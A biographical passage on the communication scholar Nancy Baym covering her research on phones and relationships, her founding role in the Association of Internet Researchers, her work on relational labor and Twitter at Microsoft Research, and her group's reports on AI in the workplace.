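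For *Put Down that Phone and Talk to Me* (2014), Hall, Baym and Miltner questioned both members of 69 pairs to test the complaint about using phones in company. Breaking society's general rules about phone manners was not associated with a worse relationship. It mattered more whether people thought that they and their partners followed their own standards, and whether they thought they agreed with each other. Texting through dinner may therefore annoy a couple who disagree about it but not a couple who both do it.

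On present evidence, Turkle is right that typed exchanges tend to create less closeness than spoken ones. Testing the larger claim, that a generation is losing the ability to converse, would require studies that measure how well young people talk and follow them for years. None of the studies described here did that. Baym can fairly call the decline unproven, but her surveys of satisfied students do not rule it out.

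### The Association of Internet Researchers

People who studied these questions worked in communication, sociology, psychology, computer science and other departments, and often had few colleagues nearby who shared their interest. Baym and others founded the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) in 1999 to bring them together, and it held its first conference at the University of Kansas in September 2000. Its first president was Steve Jones, who had edited the collections that included two of her newsgroup chapters. Baym succeeded him in 2003 and served until 2005. She and six co-editors published the first *Internet Research Annual* (2004), a selection of the best papers from the association's first three conferences. By the time of her book's second edition, the association's mailing list had about 5,000 subscribers in many countries.

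This growth raised the question of whether internet research was a discipline or a field. A discipline usually has its own departments, degrees and accepted methods, while a field can bring together people trained elsewhere. In 2005 Baym edited a special issue of *The Information Society* on whether internet research was "a virtual field, a proto-discipline, or something else". Her later advice leans toward treating it as a field that draws on older disciplines. She titled a 2009 article "A Call for Grounding in the Face of Blurred Boundaries", and in the Microsoft Research podcast she reminded new researchers that they had well over a hundred years of social theory to draw on. This advice follows from the funhouse mirror comparison, because if the internet mostly distorts familiar behavior, researchers need the older disciplines to recognize it.

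She took a similar approach to method in *Internet Inquiry*, which she edited with Annette Markham. In it, qualitative researchers, who work with interviews, observation and texts more than with statistics, explain how they handled key problems in their own studies. The book has no single set of rules, which suits a field whose members were trained in different traditions, but a beginner who wants to know which procedure is correct will have to compare the answers.

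The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) renamed its book prize for Baym. The prize recognizes the best work in internet studies, especially on the social and cultural aspects of networked media. AoIR presents the award, which includes a cash prize, at its annual conference. For the 2026 award, it accepted books published in 2025, except edited collections, and asked nominators to explain how each book drew on or contributed to the AoIR community's scholarship.

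Two recent winning books are about Black users of the internet. André Brock won in 2021 for *Distributed Blackness*, according to Georgia Tech's *Brock Wins Award for 'Distributed Blackness'*, and Catherine Knight Steele won the next year for *Digital Black Feminism*, according to AoIR's *2022 Nancy Baym Book Award Winner* (2022). Samuel Woolley won in 2024 for *Manufacturing Consensus*, a study of propaganda in an age of automation and anonymity, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Sam Woolley Announced as AoIR 2024 Nancy Baym Book Award Winner*. AoIR (2025) later chose *The Secret Life of Data* by Aram Sinnreich and Jesse Gilbert. Baym was one of six members of the 2026 award committee, according to *Two weeks left*, a notice on AoIR's mailing list.

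## Microsoft Research: relational labor, platform biography and AI at work

Microsoft opened its New England lab in 2008 to work more closely with outside researchers, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association. In 2012 the lab hired Baym and two other social media scholars, Kate Crawford and Mary Gray, to work alongside danah boyd. The lab's director, Jennifer Chayes, explained the hires in an announcement that Baym quoted on Online Fandom. Chayes wrote that the lab had to ask questions "beyond technology itself", such as why people want to use a technology and how cultural norms differ between countries.

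Baym said on the Microsoft Research podcast in 2018 that the lab had between 20 and 50 people on one floor, depending on the season. They included economists, cryptographers, mathematicians and biologists as well as computer scientists. Most had few colleagues in their own field, so they had to talk to people in other fields.

### The Social Media Collective

The social scientists were already informally calling themselves the Social Media Collective when they started a group blog in May 2011. Boyd ran the group then, according to its *Welcome to our group blog* (2011). Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how platforms moderate what people post, later joined as a Principal Researcher. The group then had five permanent members: Baym, Gray and Gillespie in Cambridge, and boyd and Crawford in New York. Postdocs, doctoral interns and visiting professors came for shorter periods.

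The group called its approach sociotechnical, meaning that it studied a technology and the people, norms and organizations around it as one system. Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work*, for example, is about the people whose hidden labor keeps automated services running.

In the podcast, Baym gave two reasons why a software company would pay for this research. She credited the first to Chayes, who compared the researchers to a portfolio of stocks. Each follows their own curiosity, and at some point the company may need exactly what one of them knows. The second was that computing had become social. People who store files in the cloud have to trust strangers with them, so a technology company without experts on social life "doesn't even really make sense". She also thought engineers tend to focus on a product's intended use, and that her group could point out other uses and their consequences.

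Baym told the University of Illinois Alumni Association in 2020 that the lab's main duty was to advance knowledge, on the assumption that this would eventually help Microsoft. She said her own role was to "spark conversations".

### Does the employer limit the criticism?

An obvious objection is that researchers may avoid criticizing their employer or its industry. *Social Media Collective*, the group's page on the Microsoft Research site, says that the lab offers "academic freedom and a commitment to hard questions" and that criticism is more effective when it comes from people who understand how technology companies work. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from the people whose independence is in question.

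Research on the wider field gives some grounds for concern. Media researcher Fabio Giglietto's overview, *Social Media Research Methods and Digital Traces*, summarizes work by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who found that about half of high-profile social media papers had industry ties that their authors should have disclosed, but most did not. Including editors and reviewers raised the share to an estimated 80 percent.

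Baym's employment by Microsoft is well known, but any influence it has on her choice of subjects is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see which studies a company's researchers decided not to do. Her first large project there was an easy test of her freedom because it dealt mainly with musicians' use of other companies' services, such as Twitter and Instagram. Her later research on Microsoft's own AI products is a harder test.

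### Relational labor

That first project was the set of musician interviews that Baym had begun before she joined. Her blog about fans had led to invitations to speak at music industry events, where she heard experts say that since people had stopped buying recordings, musicians should connect with their audiences on social media and then "monetize" them. The musicians in the room asked more basic questions, such as whether they had to use every site. Baym became interested in what the advice meant for the musicians who were supposed to follow it.

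Baym published several articles from the interviews in 2012 and 2013. In April 2014, in a plenary talk at Console-ing Passions, a feminist media conference in Columbia, Missouri, she proposed the term "relational labor" for the work that the experts were recommending. She published the talk the next year in *The Communication Review* as *Connect With Your Audience! The Relational Labor of Connection*, calling it "provocative rather than exhaustive". She had spent years studying how fans build communities, and she now asked what kind of work it takes for an artist to relate to fans.

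Baym called this relational labor. In a later interview with the fandom scholar Henry Jenkins for *Relating to Music and Music Fans*, she defined it as "the ongoing, everyday work of building and maintaining quasi-personal connections with audiences". People do this work in what Baym called the "alchemical" hope that a sense of personal connection will turn into income.

Relational labor is close to emotional labor, which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild named in 1983. Emotional labor means managing one's own feelings as part of a job, as a flight attendant does when staying pleasant to a rude passenger. Musicians do this too when they answer an unpleasant message politely. But the flight attendant will probably never see the passenger again, whereas the musician is trying to keep a relationship going for years, and each reply creates an expectation of another.

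Payment also differs. The airline pays the flight attendant to smile at passengers, whereas nobody pays a musician for answering a fan, who may or may not buy a ticket next year. Relational labor therefore shifts risk onto the worker, who puts in the hours without knowing whether they will earn anything.

### *Playing to the Crowd*

Baym's book *Playing to the Crowd* (2018) applies the idea at length. The musicians she interviewed included members of UB40 and the Cure, the English singer Billy Bragg and the Spanish songwriter Nacho Vegas, according to On Wisconsin. She chose musicians as an example of the pressure on many workers to keep up "quasi-intimate relationships" with customers. In the podcast she included researchers among these workers, who now have to find an audience for their next paper.

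The book treats music first as a form of communication and then as a commodity. Baym argues that markets took over both music and personal relationships in similar ways. People made music together long before anyone sold recordings, and talked with friends long before companies put advertising next to their conversations. Both changes affect musicians on social media, who have to be friendly and sell things in the same place.

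She also credits music fans with helping to build the internet. In the early 1970s, people at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory used its computers to store Grateful Dead lyrics. Community Memory, an early public computer network in the San Francisco Bay Area, put its first terminal in a record store. Much later, fans helped develop file sharing, which seriously damaged record companies' business. So when musicians went online to find an audience, their fans had often been there for years and had their own ways of doing things.

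Musicians became closer to their fans, in a relationship that the University of Illinois Alumni Association describes as nearer to friendship or family, but fans came to expect this closeness. In one of the quotations that open Baym's book, the cellist Zoë Keating says that her listeners are no longer amazed when she writes back and now think "of course you wrote back". In another, Mark Kelly of the rock band Marillion recalls that stars once seemed to "drop out of the sky", while now they tweet about breakfast. He was still unsure where to draw the boundaries.

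The work also never ends. Baym gives the example of a musician having coffee at home on a Sunday morning with a phone within reach. Even if the musician posts nothing, they could always turn the moment into publicity. This is the dialectical tension between connection and autonomy from her earlier research, but now the musician's income may depend on staying connected.

Many of the musicians had dealt with fans who stalked them, as Arrieta (2020) notes in a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, and they set rules about what to reveal and when to stop answering. Others wanted to keep some mystique, to protect either themselves or the music. In another part of the interview with Jenkins, Baym recalled one musician telling her that the trick was to have "boundaries without the appearance of having boundaries". Musicians who went online to meet fans also met people who hated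 their music, and Baym wanted researchers to consider how that affects them.

It is uncertain whether this work pays. When the podcast's host asked how connection turns into money, Baym answered, "It's magic, Gretchen, magic!" She then said it works for some individuals some of the time, but "for the masses, reliably, we don't know". Managers and record labels had told her that their more engaged artists did better. This is weak evidence that engagement causes success, because successful artists have more fans to talk to and often more staff to help them. A proper test would compare similar artists who put in different amounts of effort. Baym said she kept urging the economists in her lab to study the question.

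She could not have answered that question from her interviews. Several of the best-known participants had become famous before the web existed, so they could compare the two periods well but needed social media less to find an audience. The interviews are much better evidence of what the work feels like and how musicians try to limit it.

### Platform biography

In her next book, *Twitter: A Biography* (2020), Baym turned from the people who use platforms to a platform itself. She wrote it with Jean Burgess, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology in Australia. A platform is hard to study over time because it keeps changing. Twitter had different rules, tools and customs in 2017 than it had in 2007.

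Their solution, platform biography, is to follow individual features. The researcher chooses one and traces how it began and how its uses and meanings changed as users, outside developers and the company each tried to shape it. Baym and Burgess gave separate chapters to features such as the hashtag and the retweet.

The retweet shows how this works. At first Twitter had no button for reposting someone else's message. Users copied the text by hand and put "RT" and the author's name in front, often trimming the original to make room for a comment. In late 2009 the company introduced a button that reposted the whole message under its author's name. The button made sharing faster and easier to count, but it did not allow comments, and many people kept copying messages by hand. In 2015 Twitter let users quote a message and comment above it.

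Throughout this history, a retweet could be a recommendation, a courtesy to a friend or a way to ridicule someone, and many journalists stated in their profiles that their retweets were not endorsements. Tracing the feature's history shows that users invented the practice, the company turned part of it into software, and users then objected to what the software left out. A history of the company alone might begin with the button and credit its engineers with the idea. Baym had described similar behavior by users of r.a.t.s., who adopted a label for off-topic posts and gave it social uses that nobody had planned.

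According to Microsoft Research, Baym and Burgess said in a webinar about the book that students and ordinary users could apply the method without inside access to a company. This is an advantage because companies rarely open their records. Without that access, however, the method works best for features people can see. Outsiders often have to guess when and why the formula that ranks messages changed, though such a change may matter more than a new button.

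Baym returned to the subject after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, when employees were leaving and users were mourning the site under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. In a blog post with that title, she asked "what IS the Twitter that is dying?" The question follows from the method, because if a platform consists of its features and the habits and meanings people attach to them, the software can keep running after much of what its users valued has gone.

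### From humor to Copilot

Baym's first work on AI also came out of the lab's mix of disciplines. In 2019 she co-wrote *Humor in Word Embeddings*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways end up close together. The researchers asked people which single words were funny and found that embeddings could partly predict their answers, including individual differences in taste. In her 1995 study of jokes on r.a.t.s., Baym had found humor that depended on the group's shared history. Single words leave out that history, so the 2019 result covers a much simpler kind of humor.

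The same year, she and several colleagues presented a conference paper on memes about Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office from 1997 and became one of Microsoft's best-known failures. This subject was closer to her earlier research because it concerned what people make of a technology after its release.

The Covid-19 pandemic turned her attention to the workplace. In 2021 she co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article *What a Year of WFH Has Done to Our Relationships at Work*. It reported that teams had become more isolated from one another and that employees' connections outside their immediate teams had, in the words of a Microsoft Research summary, "shrunk dramatically".

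Her group's next workplace projects involved Microsoft's product teams. One internship, with the makers of the company's internal social networks, was about leaders, employees and connection. A later one was about how organizations adopt Copilot, the company's AI assistant. According to the internship notice, the intern would spend 12 weeks working with both the social scientists in Cambridge and the user researchers for Viva, Microsoft's software for employee communication and feedback.

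The objection about her employer applies most strongly here. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has a direct interest in learning how to get people to use it. Researchers who study adoption can examine why workers resist a tool and whether they have good reasons, or they can take adoption as the goal and look for ways around the resistance.

### The New Future of Work reports

Baym's most visible work on AI is part of the New Future of Work initiative, a large collective project. According to Microsoft's *The New Future of Work*, the initiative began during the pandemic with research on remote work and turned to language models in 2023. Baym was one of eleven editors of its fifth annual report, *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2025*, which more than 50 people wrote. The report reviews research from inside and outside the company and states that it represents the contributors' perspectives,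 not Microsoft's corporate views. She was also one of ten authors of an April 2026 post about the report, Microsoft Research's *New Future of Work* (2026).

The report's theme is that AI had so far helped individuals more than groups. According to the post, teams that use AI often do worse than they should, sometimes worse than one person using AI alone. The post gives no figures for this finding, so its size is hard to judge from the post. Its explanation is that developers built these systems for single users. It describes two remedies that researchers are trying. One is to build AI for a particular part of teamwork, such as arguing the opposite side in a discussion or drawing out minority views. The other is to train a system on teams' final results so that it learns what helps.

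A second finding concerns common ground, the shared understanding that people build as they talk. People constantly check whether they have understood each other, while AI systems often answer as if everything were clear. The post's example of a solution is CollabLLM, which trains language models to ask clarifying questions over several turns. It improved task performance and made the exchanges more interactive.

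A third is that whether people take up AI at work depends heavily on those around them. Butler and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Kelly and colleagues, which found that norms learned from leaders and peers influence the intention to use AI. They also cite Tursunbayeva and Chalutz-Ben Gal (2024), among others, for the finding that employees experiment more and share what they learn when they trust their organization. Some of the evidence that workers resist tools imposed from above comes from an internal Microsoft study, which outsiders cannot check. According to the post, workers also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, because in several studies people rated employees who used it as less capable even when their work was identical to that of others. Managers who had used AI themselves judged more fairly.

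Some of the findings in the post are awkward for a company that sells AI. It cites a US survey in which 40 percent of employees had received "workslop" in the past month, AI-generated material that looks polished but is inaccurate or useless. It also cites evidence that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to similar, less exposed jobs. Its opening summary says that organizations treating AI as a "collaborative partner" benefit most, a claim that suits Microsoft's commercial interests. The post offers much less support for that claim than for the problems.

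Neither publication necessarily represents Baym's personal view. The post suggests that using a language model is a kind of teamwork with the millions of people whose online writing went into it. Baym's own 2026 essay about the previous decade of social media, "It's Bad: What Now?", has a very different tone. According to Fabio Giglietto's summary, *It's Bad*, she concluded that things had become worse on every count, and one of her examples was generative AI that scrapes users' posts and creates new harms.

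The essay also criticizes her own field. She wrote that ten years of sharp scholarly criticism had not changed the direction of the platforms, and she urged researchers to work with other disciplines and sectors to have more effect. The essay is some of the best evidence that Microsoft did not stop her from publicly criticizing the technology industry, though it is not a study of a Microsoft product.

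### Her present role

At Microsoft, Baym rose from Principal Researcher in 2012 to Senior Principal Researcher by 2020, and the Social Media Collective called her its Senior Principal Research Manager in 2023. The December 2025 report lists her as Partner Research Manager. The April 2026 post gives the 2023 title again, judging by the order of its authors. "Partner" is the higher rank at Microsoft, so the title in the post is probably out of date.

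The Social Media Collective, the group she managed, has since closed. In the second half of 2025 or soon after, it announced that it might hire its first new permanent researcher in more than a decade. On June 23, 2026, Gray (2026) wrote in *Status Update* that she would leave Microsoft Research on July 1 to start a project on data that community organizations govern themselves, while remaining a senior fellow at a Microsoft institute. Soon afterward, the group announced "with both celebration and sadness" that it was coming to a close.

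Chayes's portfolio comparison also applies to the closure, since an investor can sell a stock bought for its possible future value. Whatever the reasons in this case, a company can end a line of research more easily than a university can remove its tenured professors. Baym's position since the closure is unconfirmed.
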